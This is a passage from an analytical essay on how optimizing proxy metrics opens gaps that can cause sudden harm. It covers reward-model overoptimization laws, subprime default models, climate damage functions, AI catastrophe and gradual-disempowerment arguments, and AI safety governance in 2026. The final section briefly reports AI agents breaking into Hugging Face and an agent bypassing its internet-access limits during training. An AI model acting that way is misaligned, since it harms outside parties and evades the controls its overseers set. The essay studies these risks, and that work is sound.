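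The deposit supports the case for better proxies, because it made advertised quality a more reliable sign of real quality. An earlier experiment with human buyers had found the same effect, so its direction carried over from people to AI agents, but its size was unstable. When sellers could exchange messages and received news of a price war, there were 8 counterfeit sales with deposits and 10 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Even without deposits, counterfeit sales in these markets were about four fifths lower than in the original version.

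Replacing people with AI can also weaken an institution that works well for people. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 auction experiment in which Vernon Smith showed that human traders soon settle near the price that balances supply and demand. Each trader knows only their own price limit and tries to make a profit. By the fifth round, human traders' prices varied around the balancing price by 3.5%, compared with 12%, 16% and 28% for three AI models.

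Each trader's profit stands in for the total gain from trade, and the auction is supposed to make the pursuit of profit produce that gain. The AI traders achieved only 67% to 91% of the possible gain in the last round. GPT-5.4 agents often raised or lowered their offers by a cent at a time and completed few trades, whereas the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best. Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size, so this is weak evidence about capability. It is better evidence that, under the same market rules, how well the pursuit of profit produces total gain can depend on who is trading.

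Gao and colleagues found that the constants in their laws changed with the proxy and the optimization method. The outcomes of simulated markets also vary with the model, the rules and the amount of communication, so there is no good reason to expect laboratory constants to hold in an economy.

### Testing the formula without its constants

The formula might still carry over even if its constants do not. Let x be the distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) divided by its value at the peak, so that x = 2 means twice as far as the peak. As a share of the largest gain, the two laws of Gao and colleagues become

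- Best-of-n: x(2 − x)
- Reinforcement learning: x(1 − log x)

The constants have cancelled out, so once someone has located the peak and measured the gain there, each law predicts the rest of the curve.

| Distance relative to the peak (x) | Best-of-n, share of largest gain | Reinforcement learning, share of largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |

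One might expect the formula to disappear when thousands of different firms are averaged together, but averaging alone preserves it. Suppose that firm i always moves kᵢ times as far as some common level of pressure D, and follows the reinforcement-learning law with constants aᵢ and bᵢ. Its gain is

kᵢD(aᵢ − bᵢ log kᵢ − bᵢ log D).

The average over all firms therefore has the same form, D(A − B log D), where A is the average of kᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ log kᵢ) and B is the average of kᵢbᵢ. However, it can peak at a different point from any individual firm. Suppose two firms both have a = 1 and b = 0.25, but one moves four times as far as the other under the same pressure. The slower firm peaks at D = 20 and the faster one at D = 5, while their average peaks at about 6.6.

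This only works if the firms are independent. If customers move to whichever firm has the highest proxy score, the firms that optimize hardest get more weight as pressure rises, and the average can fall sooner and more steeply. If firms copy one another, their distances no longer stay in proportion. Interaction between firms is therefore a much more serious objection to the formula than differences between them.

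So far there is little evidence for or against the claim that the formula applies to economies. No one has tested it on an economy, and a test would require a measure of pressure that is proportional to d. Even in the laboratory, Rafailov and colleagues could not tell which of two formulas fitted better.

### What would justify a transfer

Engineers face a similar problem when they test a small model of a car or an aircraft in a wind tunnel. They compare dimensionless quantities, which have no units. One is the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the air's kinematic viscosity. A model a tenth of the full size needs ten times the speed to have the same Reynolds number in the same air. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, that would mean 300 metres per second, close to the speed of sound, where air behaves differently. The Mach number, which is speed divided by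 the speed of sound, would then no longer match, so matching one quantity is not enough if another also matters.

For a metric, at least four pure numbers could matter:

- pressure relative to the turning point, x
- the number of further institutions that each break pushes over the edge, Jf
- the strength of people's reaction to retraining, εβ/γ
- the time people need to learn to game the metric, divided by the time between revisions

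In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the second and third are effectively zero, because no other institutions were present and the target did not react. Their curve is therefore most likely to apply to an organization that optimizes an internal metric for a short time, and less likely to apply to a setting like the US military academies, where cheating spread from student to student.

Engineers derived their ratios from the equations of fluid motion. Nobody has comparable equations for institutions, so the list above could easily be missing something important. A researcher could look for omissions by testing at intermediate scales, checking whether the same scaled curve fits a laboratory model, a simulated market, a market with real people and a single region of a platform.

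Small tests of this kind have produced mixed results. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, the people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. But these figures measure persuasiveness, which is the proxy. El and Zou did not test whether people were deceived, and they point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabricated claims. Struski and colleagues did the reverse, replacing people with AI traders, and the result did not carry over.

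Researchers should also settle on their forecasts in advance, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n, and publish them. In an economy, researchers can choose the measure of pressure, the goal and the starting date in many ways, so a forecast for a public metric would need to specify all three, along with a margin of error.

### An experiment that could count against either side

A university could test the formula with about 1,200 people, divided into 60 online markets of 20 buyers. AI agents would act as sellers. For each product, an agent would write n descriptions and post the one scored highest by a model that predicts buyers' choices. The researchers could set the pressure exactly by choosing n. The proxy would be the model's score, and the target would be how satisfied buyers were after using the product.

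In half the markets, each seller would have its own buyers, and the model of the buyers' choices would stay fixed. In the other half, sellers would compete for the same buyers and could copy one another's descriptions, and the researchers would retrain the model weekly on recent purchases. Each half would have five markets at each of six values of n: 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024.

The researchers would run the isolated markets first and publish a forecast for the competitive ones. If satisfaction in the isolated markets peaked at n = 16, then under the best-of-n law, competitive markets would be expected to keep 90% of the largest gain at n = 64, 67% at 256 and 36% at 1,024. At the end, the researchers would reset n to 1 in every market and keep measuring satisfaction.

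The result would count against extrapolation if satisfaction in the competitive markets collapsed at n = 64, or if it stayed low after n returned to 1. Best-of-n sampling cannot produce a sudden drop by itself, so a collapse only in the competitive markets would have to come from competition, copying or retraining. If the competitive markets followed the same formula but peaked elsewhere, only the claim about constants would fail.

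If the forecast held in the competitive markets, and again with different products, the result would count against the sceptics, because the factors they say invalidate laboratory curves would have made little difference. If satisfaction never fell in either half, even the claim that a turning point exists would be wrong for this metric over this range.

Five markets per setting would allow only a rough test. If the share of the largest gain varied between markets with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of five would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The researchers could easily distinguish the predicted 67% from 30%, but not from 60%. An experiment lasting a few weeks would also leave out new companies, lawsuits and changes in the law. A successful forecast would therefore justify a larger trial on a real platform before anyone applied the formula to an economy.

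## How a smoothly growing gap can cause sudden harm

Even with a perfect forecast of the proxy gap, a regulator would also need to know the damage function, meaning how much harm a gap of each size causes, to predict when people will get hurt.

Suppose the gap between a metric and its goal grows by one point a year, and the strain it puts on an institution is 0.1 times the square of the gap. A buffer, such as spare staff, absorbs the first 10 units of strain each year.

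| Year | Gap | Strain | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 11 | 11 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 12 | 14.4 | 4.4 |
| 15 | 15 | 22.5 | 12.5 |

There is no harm for ten years, then 2.1 units in year 11 and 4.4 in year 12. The gap grew by one point in year 11, as it had every year before, but anyone who had seen only the last column would probably look for something that went wrong that year.

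The damage is convex, meaning each extra point of gap adds more strain than the one before. Convexity alone would give plenty of warning, because harm would start at 0.1 in the first year and build up, but the buffer removes that warning.

A buffer that doesn't refill is more dangerous. If the institution has 10 units of savings and can't replace them, the strain of the first six years uses up 9.1 and the rest run out in year 7. Harm is 4.0 units in year 7 and 6.4 in year 8, when no savings are left to absorb the strain. Reducing the gap to 6 points would still leave 3.6 units of harm a year, although a gap of 6 did no harm while the savings lasted.

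An institution can also slowly lose its ability to correct mistakes. Suppose each mistake in a company's records causes an average of 1.5 more the following month unless staff catch it first. If they catch half, a batch of 100 mistakes leads to 400 in total. If the share they catch then falls by five percentage points a year, a new batch of 100 leads to 571 mistakes in the first year of decline, 1,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third. In the fourth year, staff catch only 30%, and the mistakes never stop multiplying. The arithmetic is the same as for schools that push one another past a threshold, but here only the checking gets worse, while the links between mistakes stay the same.

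### Default models before 2007

Researchers measured the gap year by year in US subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Lenders increasingly sold these loans to investors, a practice called securitization. They sold an average of about 35% between 1997 and 2000, and about 70% from 2001.

Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but not what a loan officer might find out with some effort, such as an impending job loss or an inflated appraisal. A lender has a reason to find out these things only if it keeps the loan. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that the same credit score therefore came to indicate a riskier borrower, and presents this as a case of the Lucas critique. The published version (2015) adds that lenders had an incentive to make loans that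 looked good on the reported characteristics even if unreported ones suggested a worse borrower.

They fitted a statistical model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the model's average error.

| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Share of defaults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
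| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The share of defaults that the model missed rose by between 7 and 14 percentage points every year. Actual defaults fell until the loans of 2003, so anyone watching only the default rate would have thought lending was getting safer. The results also came late, since the two-year default rate for loans made in 2005 was not available until 2007. The error looks less gradual when measured in percentage points rather than as a share of defaults, because it stayed between 4 and 5 points for the first three years and then climbed to 25.5.

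Several checks support the explanation. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios accounted for 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders had stopped using other information. From 2003 on, the errors were larger for low-documentation loans, where a loan officer's own enquiries matter most. When Rajan and colleagues predicted defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off, the average error was close to zero.

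Falling house prices also mattered. When the researchers refitted the model each year with all earlier loans, the error for 2006 loans dropped from 25.5 points to 15.1. Including later house prices as well reduced it to 6.1. For loans from 2001 to 2004, house prices made little difference. So the gap had been growing for years before prices fell, and the fall made the damage much worse. There is also evidence that default models failed in a period when private securitization barely existed, so lenders' incentives are unlikely to be the only cause.

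Investors in the safest, AAA-rated slices of these loans had a buffer, because other investors bore the first losses. Suppose the other investors absorb losses of up to 15%, and each defaulted loan loses half its value. Default rates of 14%, 21% and 33% then produce losses of 7%, 10.5% and 16.5%, and only the last reaches the AAA investors. An index based on AAA-rated subprime slices fell by about 45% in the eight months from July 2007. Prices depend on expected losses, so they can collapse before the buffer runs out.

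Rajan and colleagues found no relation between the size of the buffers protecting the AAA slices and the model's error in loan pools from 2005 and 2006 with many poorly documented loans. One would expect this if the people who set the buffers relied on similar models. Standard & Poor's, a rating agency, raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, four months after the index started to fall.

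### Damage functions in climate economics

Climate economists have closely studied how harm depends on a slowly growing quantity. Their models usually assume that damage grows with the square of warming, so twice the warming does four times the damage. Experience of mild warming can't confirm that this holds for severe warming. Suppose one economist thinks T degrees of warming reduces income by 0.25T² percent, and another adds a term of 0.001T⁶. At 2°C they expect losses of 1.0% and 1.1%, a difference too small to detect in data, but at 6°C they expect losses of 9% and 56%.

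In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, Weitzman (2010) asked how far the quadratic damage function might mislead economists, especially when combined with a probability distribution that makes extreme temperatures very rare. He treated limits on greenhouse gases as insurance against those extremes. But a higher chance of extreme warming doesn't by itself determine how much to spend. If the value of an extra dollar to people after a catastrophe is limited, a distribution with fewer extremes can even justify more spending, depending on the damage function and how much people dislike risk.

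Some of the extreme damage could come from tipping points such as thawing permafrost. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) combined earlier studies of eight tipping points and estimated that together they raise the social cost of carbon, the total damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, by about 25%, with roughly a one-in-ten chance of more than doubling it. Permafrost and methane frozen under the oceans had the largest effects.

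The evidence behind this estimate is thin. Dietz and colleagues found 52 papers that modelled the economic consequences of a tipping point, only 21 of which had a basis in geophysics. They said most of their figures were probably too low, because the literature leaves out some tipping points and some interactions between them. After Keen and colleagues criticized the work in a letter to the same journal, Dietz and colleagues replied in 2022 that their work was informative even if the estimates were a "probable lower bound".

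An average increase of 25% can still include a tipping point, because averaging smooths out sudden jumps. If a tipping point would cost 10% of income and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 4°C, the expected loss rises smoothly across that range, by half a percentage point for every tenth of a degree. But the actual loss will jump from nothing to 10% at the threshold. A smooth damage function may therefore reflect economists' uncertainty about where the threshold is rather than how the damage will unfold. Nobody has a damage function, even a disputed one, for the gap between a public metric and its goal.

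### Many small harms and one trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that many AI systems could together cause a catastrophe through smaller disruptions that spread and reinforce one another. These disruptions use up society's buffers and make it worse at correcting itself, until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. She calls this risk "accumulative", in contrast to the more familiar "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster.

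Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated content has made public debate almost impossible, and attackers can use household devices against power grids. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, and distrust hinders a joint response. An attack on this scale might be catastrophic even for a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't illustrate very well how a modest shock could bring down a weakened one.

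To the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. But the pandemic is better evidence that disruption spreads quickly than that recovery is impossible. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that this complexity calls for better monitoring, which is reasonable but does not show that a critical threshold exists. She does not say where such thresholds would lie, and calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

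### Losing influence while output grows

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline that needs no trigger. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on human work. About 60% of US output has gone to labour for over a century. If AI can do the work better, companies that keep people in charge will lose to companies that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to represent its citizens. Economic growth would then stop being a good proxy for human welfare, because it was one only while growth required people.

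Economic growth could hide a fall in labour's share of output. Suppose output doubles every ten years, from 100 to 800, while labour's share falls from 60% to 40%, then 20%, then 5%. Total wages are then 60, 80, 80 and 40. If necessities cost 50 throughout, wages first fall short in the third decade, after more than twenty years of growth. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people remain well off but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to meet basic needs. They accept that government payments or ownership of capital could keep people comfortable, but these wouldn't necessarily keep them in control.

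*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues as gradual loss of control, but the two predict different paths. Kasirzadeh's ends at a tipping point, while the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe could be smooth to the end and still be irreversible. Christiano's story contains a version of each.

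In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that they neglect organized resistance, such as the Luddites and strikes over AI in the creative industries, and assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, even though the European Union, China and the United States have different rules.

Part of this criticism goes too far. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond with more of it, and she allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. But neither they nor Jedlička show whether resistance would succeed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

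Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could by itself cause a sudden social break, much as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. If so, serious harm could start without any change in the gap between the metric and its goal.

The steps in these arguments have very different support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A gap can widen while visible results improve | Measured in subprime loans from 2001 to 2003 |
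| Buffers can be too small where the gap is largest | Some evidence from mortgage pools of 2005 and 2006 |
| Damage grows faster than the gap | Usual assumption for warming, unmeasured for public metrics |
| AI harms in different areas jointly weaken society | Conjecture, illustrated by a scenario |
| Society has a critical point beyond which it can't recover | Conjecture |
| AI replaces most human work | Forecast |
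| Institutions neglect people whose work they don't need | Reasoned argument, never observed across a whole economy |
| Resistance fails to stop the process | Disputed |

### Measuring what is left of the buffer

In the first example, the useful number to track is strain as a share of the buffer, which is 25% in year 5, 64% in year 8 and 81% in year 9. Tracking only the gap would show a straight line, and tracking only harm would show ten zeros.

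The buffer can also shrink. If it starts at 10 units and loses half a unit a year, harm begins in year 8 instead of year 11, even though the gap grows as before. This is a particular danger where efficiency is a target, because spare capacity looks like waste until something goes wrong. A hospital that closes beds because they are usually empty lowers its costs but has less room in an epidemic.

Mortgage investors could have estimated their remaining buffer by rechecking the jobs and house values of a sample of borrowers, then comparing the likely losses with the amount that other investors would absorb. The time that mistakes take to die out is a good measure of an institution's ability to correct itself. In the company records example, a batch of mistakes halves in 2.4 months when staff catch 50%, 6.6 months when they catch 40%, and 27 months when they catch 35%. Managers could see recovery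 slowing well before mistakes started to multiply without limit.

Kasirzadeh suggests that different sectors have separate monitoring bodies, which would share data on emerging risks much as financial regulators track risks to the whole system. These bodies would need information that doesn't come from the metric, or their estimates of the buffer could be wrong in the same way as the estimates of the gap. They would also have to be careful about what they publish, because news that a bank's buffer is nearly gone can start a run. And if regulators reward institutions for reporting large buffers, the reported buffer becomes another proxy.

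## Precautionary or adaptive governance

A regulator usually has to choose a rule before anyone knows how large the gap is or how much buffer is left. Under adaptive governance, the regulator acts, measures the target and corrects the rule. Under precautionary governance, the regulator limits the pressure before any damage shows, for example by capping the money that depends on exam scores.

The case for adapting is strongest when the gap grows smoothly, because a regulator who pushes a target past the point where it does the most good does little harm and can reverse the change. Limits also do harm that goes unrecorded. A ban on tying English hospital managers' jobs to waiting times would have protected doctors' decisions from distortion, but it would probably also have prevented the 14% fall in deaths, and nobody would have known. Hillebrand and colleagues also warned that a published limit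 can become a number to aim for.

The case for precaution is that measurement takes time and some damage lasts. Default rates on subprime loans took two years to measure, and the behavior of the smaller traffic agents did not indicate that larger ones would stop on the ramp.

How long the damage lasts matters more than how suddenly it arrives. Suppose higher stakes would add 6 points of learning a year for ten years. But if raising the stakes crosses a threshold, learning drops 25 points below its present level, and the ministry notices after a year and reverses the change. If learning then recovers at once, risking 25 points to gain 60 is worthwhile as long as the chance of a threshold is below 71%. If learning stays down for all ten years, the loss is 250 points, and the chance has to be below 19%. If there is no threshold, a ministry that keeps the stakes low gives up 60 points of learning.

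Even if the gap grows smoothly, adaptive governance has to start measuring at low optimization pressure. If viewers' satisfaction falls by five points for each nat of pressure, the first nat does as much harm as the sixth. A platform that waits for a breaking point will never find one, and will harm viewers in the meantime.

### Limits and charges

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked whether a planner should fix the amount of an activity or put a price on it. With full knowledge, the planner could get the same result either way. But planners rarely know producers' costs. Fixing the amount then leaves the cost uncertain, while setting a price fixes the cost of an extra unit but leaves the amount uncertain.

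For a harmful activity, his formula for the advantage of a charge over a limit is

σ²(C″ − D″)/(2C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about the cost of cutting back by one more unit, C″ is how fast that cost rises, and D″ is how fast the damage from an extra unit rises. A limit is better than a charge when D″ is larger than C″, and worse when D″ is smaller.

Exam drilling can illustrate both cases. Suppose the ministry estimates that an extra weekly hour of drilling is worth 15 units to a school, minus one unit for each hour the school already spends. The true value is 2 units higher or lower, with equal probability, and only the school knows which. At 5 hours, an extra hour does 10 units of damage, which equals its estimated value to the school, so the ministry's best guess is either a limit of 5 hours or a charge of 10 units per hour.

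| Rise in damage per extra hour | Best number of hours | Hours under limit | Hours under charge | Average loss, limit | Average loss, charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (steep) | 4.6 or 5.4 | 5 | 3 or 7 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.25 (nearly flat) | 3.4 or 6.6 | 5 | 3 or 7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

When damage is steep, the best number of hours hardly depends on what drilling is worth to the school, so a fixed limit comes close to it. When damage is nearly flat, the school should drill more if drilling is worth more, and a charge allows this. A charge that rose hour by hour exactly as the damage does would work better than either, but the ministry would need to know the damage function to set it. Weitzman concentrated on single prices and quantities because they are simple and easy to understand.

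His examples of steep damage include the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. By the same reasoning, a metric with a known breaking point calls for a limit rather than a charge. But his comparison applies only while the planner cannot change the rule. If planners could revise it continually and producers responded at once, his reasons for choosing one over the other would no longer apply. The choice therefore matters less for a ministry that can correct its rules every month than for one that needs new legislation.

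When damage builds up over many years, the harm from each extra unit can be nearly constant within any one year. For greenhouse gases, Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, find that a price yields several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit. *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* challenges the usual ranking. New technology lasts, so a surprise in the cost of cutting emissions today also changes how much pollution will build up later, and with it the damage from an extra tonne. A ranking based only on the slopes of marginal cost and marginal damage leaves this out. Gaming might build up in a similar way, if each year of test drilling drives out a few more of the teachers who can teach any other way. The harm from extra drilling would then look nearly constant within a single year, even if the eventual loss were severe.

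### When nobody knows where the threshold is

A threshold makes expected damage steep only if the regulator knows roughly where it is. Suppose that crossing it would do 100 units of damage, and that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15 hours of drilling. Each extra hour in that range then adds 10 units to the expected damage. This is the flat case, in which a charge does better than a limit, except near the bottom of the range, where the expected damage from an extra hour jumps from zero to 10. A ministry that cares more about the worst case than the average may still want a limit.

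*Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) works out when the threat of a sudden shift should make a manager more careful. The manager harvests a renewable stock, such as fish, and wants the most valuable stream of income. Without the threat, the best stock is the one at which an extra fish left in the water adds to growth at the interest rate. For example, if growth is s(1 − s), where s is the stock as a share of its natural maximum, and the interest rate is 5%, the manager solves 1 − 2s = 0.05 and keeps s at 0.475.

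| What the shift does | Risk doesn't depend on the stock | Risk rises as the stock shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys the stock | Keep a smaller stock | Could go either way |
| Slows the stock's growth | No change | Keep a larger stock |

If there is a 5% yearly risk of losing everything and the manager can't change it, fish left in the water are a worse investment, and the best stock falls to 0.45. Caution is clearly right only when the shift slows growth and a larger stock makes the shift less likely. For instance, if the yearly risk is 0.1(1 − s)², where s is the stock, and a shift would cut the natural maximum by a quarter, the best stock rises to about 0.51.

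Officials can also use up public trust in an exam. If they believe that coaching companies will soon make the exam worthless whatever the ministry does, they have a reason to rely on it more heavily while the public still trusts it. The argument for restraint depends on showing them that relying on the exam more heavily will make it worthless sooner.

In this model the manager never learns anything new about the risk. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who does learn, by observing how the climate responds in each period. If warming reaches a new high and no tipping occurs, the threshold must lie at a higher temperature. In the simulations, possible tipping points raise the optimal carbon tax, by an amount that grows over time, and lower the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. A policymaker can therefore combine learning with precaution, in the form of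 a rising tax. But this kind of learning requires the effects of crossing a threshold to appear quickly. If the damage takes years to appear, a period without visible change is much weaker evidence that no threshold has been crossed.

### Why an uncertain threshold undoes cooperation

Competing companies or countries find it harder to act on an uncertain threshold than a single regulator does. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each to contribute to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed too few, each member lost €15 on average. Before deciding, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

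When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, 16 of 20 groups were certain to miss it, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of missing it. The groups facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets, about 167 chips on average, but contributed fewer than 80. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

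The second experiment, in Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, shows that a small increase in uncertainty about a threshold can stop groups from avoiding a loss. When the threshold was between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups made certain they would avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the threshold was between 140 and 160, none of the ten groups avoided the loss.

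Simple arithmetic predicts this. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to the student who buys it, for a net cost of €0.95. Once a group's total is inside a range ten chips wide, another chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. In a range twenty chips wide, it is worth only €0.75. If the range is wider than 15.8 chips, the benefit to the buyer is less than the net cost, so each student would rather let somebody else pay, although the group as a whole would still gain from full protection.

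Keeping quiet about a suspected threshold would not help, since *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. Barrett and Dannenberg instead recommend changing the incentives, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. The students in their experiment played once for small sums and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Companies that meet repeatedly and answer to a regulator might cooperate more.

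### Whether a warning would come

Early warnings could help regulators and competitors by narrowing the uncertainty. Most proposals rely on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose random shocks with a variance of 1 hit a lake every month. If half of each disturbance remains a month later, the lake's fluctuations have a variance of 1.3. If nine tenths remains, the variance is 5.3, and successive months resemble each other more. Researchers therefore look for rising variance and rising autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next.

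Experimenters have found early warning signals in systems they deliberately pushed towards collapse, including a whole lake. Historical records are weaker evidence, because researchers tend to choose records that contain a collapse. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations in constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point, but 266 of them died out by chance. Before collapsing, these populations showed rising variance and autocorrelation more often than a random sample of the simulations did.

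A population that dies out by chance first goes through a run of bad luck, which looks like slowing down in the data. Conditions have not deteriorated, so recovery is still the likelier outcome at the time of the supposed warning. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, stress that such a pattern, found by looking back from a collapse, is not an early warning of a chance transition. A more demanding method, which fitted a model of a system approaching a tipping point, raised no false alarms in the 266 cases, though they caution that it may not be immune to the bias from looking back.

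A regulator also needs to know how often the warning sign appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 institutions will tip this year, and that the sign appears in 80% of those and in 20% of the rest. The regulator will see 16 correct warnings and 196 false ones, so fewer than one warning in thirteen will be correct.

Predicting when a system will tip is even harder. Ben-Yami and colleagues argued in 2024 that the uncertainties are too large to predict, by extrapolating from historical data, when major parts of the climate system will tip. Critical slowing down would not have given warning about the cars on the ramp, because merging did not become less stable as the agents grew.

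Even a correct warning can come too late. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a ten-round game in groups of five. Some groups first believed they needed to contribute between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that they needed between 145 and 155. They contributed much more from then on, but they could add at most 100 tokens in the five remaining rounds, and only 36% of them reached 150. That compares with 28% of the groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start, a difference that could easily be chance. The cost of contributing also mattered, since only 64% of groups reached 150 even when they knew the exact threshold from the start.

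### AI rules in late 2026

AI developers already use thresholds as policy. In their safety frameworks, they name dangerous capabilities in advance and promise stricter safeguards for models that reach them. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, where its framework requires the strongest protection. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It began releasing a more limited version the same week.

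A capability threshold makes most sense if harm rises steeply at some level of capability, as it did in some of the simulations by Pan and colleagues. But a company might also choose a threshold because a pass-or-fail test is easier to enforce than a sliding scale of safeguards. Weitzman makes a similar point about mines, where regulators can hardly measure how much pollution seeps out but can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. A Critical level is therefore no evidence that danger jumps there, and models just below it may already do harm.

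Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge was based on the assumption that the danger could justify stopping even if no other company did. The new policy relies on regular risk reports and safety roadmaps, which suit risks that grow gradually enough for the company to notice and correct them. The change also resembles what happened in the chip experiments, since a company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping while its rivals may cross the threshold anyway.

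OpenAI's pauses were mostly reactions to incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it suspended some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This adaptive governance depends on early failures being visible and small enough to recover from, but the first of these failures had already harmed another company.

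Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Pacing makes sense if a rapid change can push a system past a threshold when a slow one would not, as Hastings and colleagues found for ecosystems. It also helps if the gap grows smoothly, because regulators have more time to make each correction.

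Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei, but others opposed a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied a general slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's delay of its own model. His position assumes each company can catch its own problems before they spread. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). His objection is about the downsides of limits and could apply whether the gap grows smoothly or breaks at a threshold, though it is weakest if the damage would be hard to reverse.

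Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company can set the pace of the industry alone. Nobody knows where a dangerous threshold lies, or whether there is one, so each developer has the same reason as the students to pledge restraint and then do less than it promised, unless someone can penalize it for breaking the pledge.
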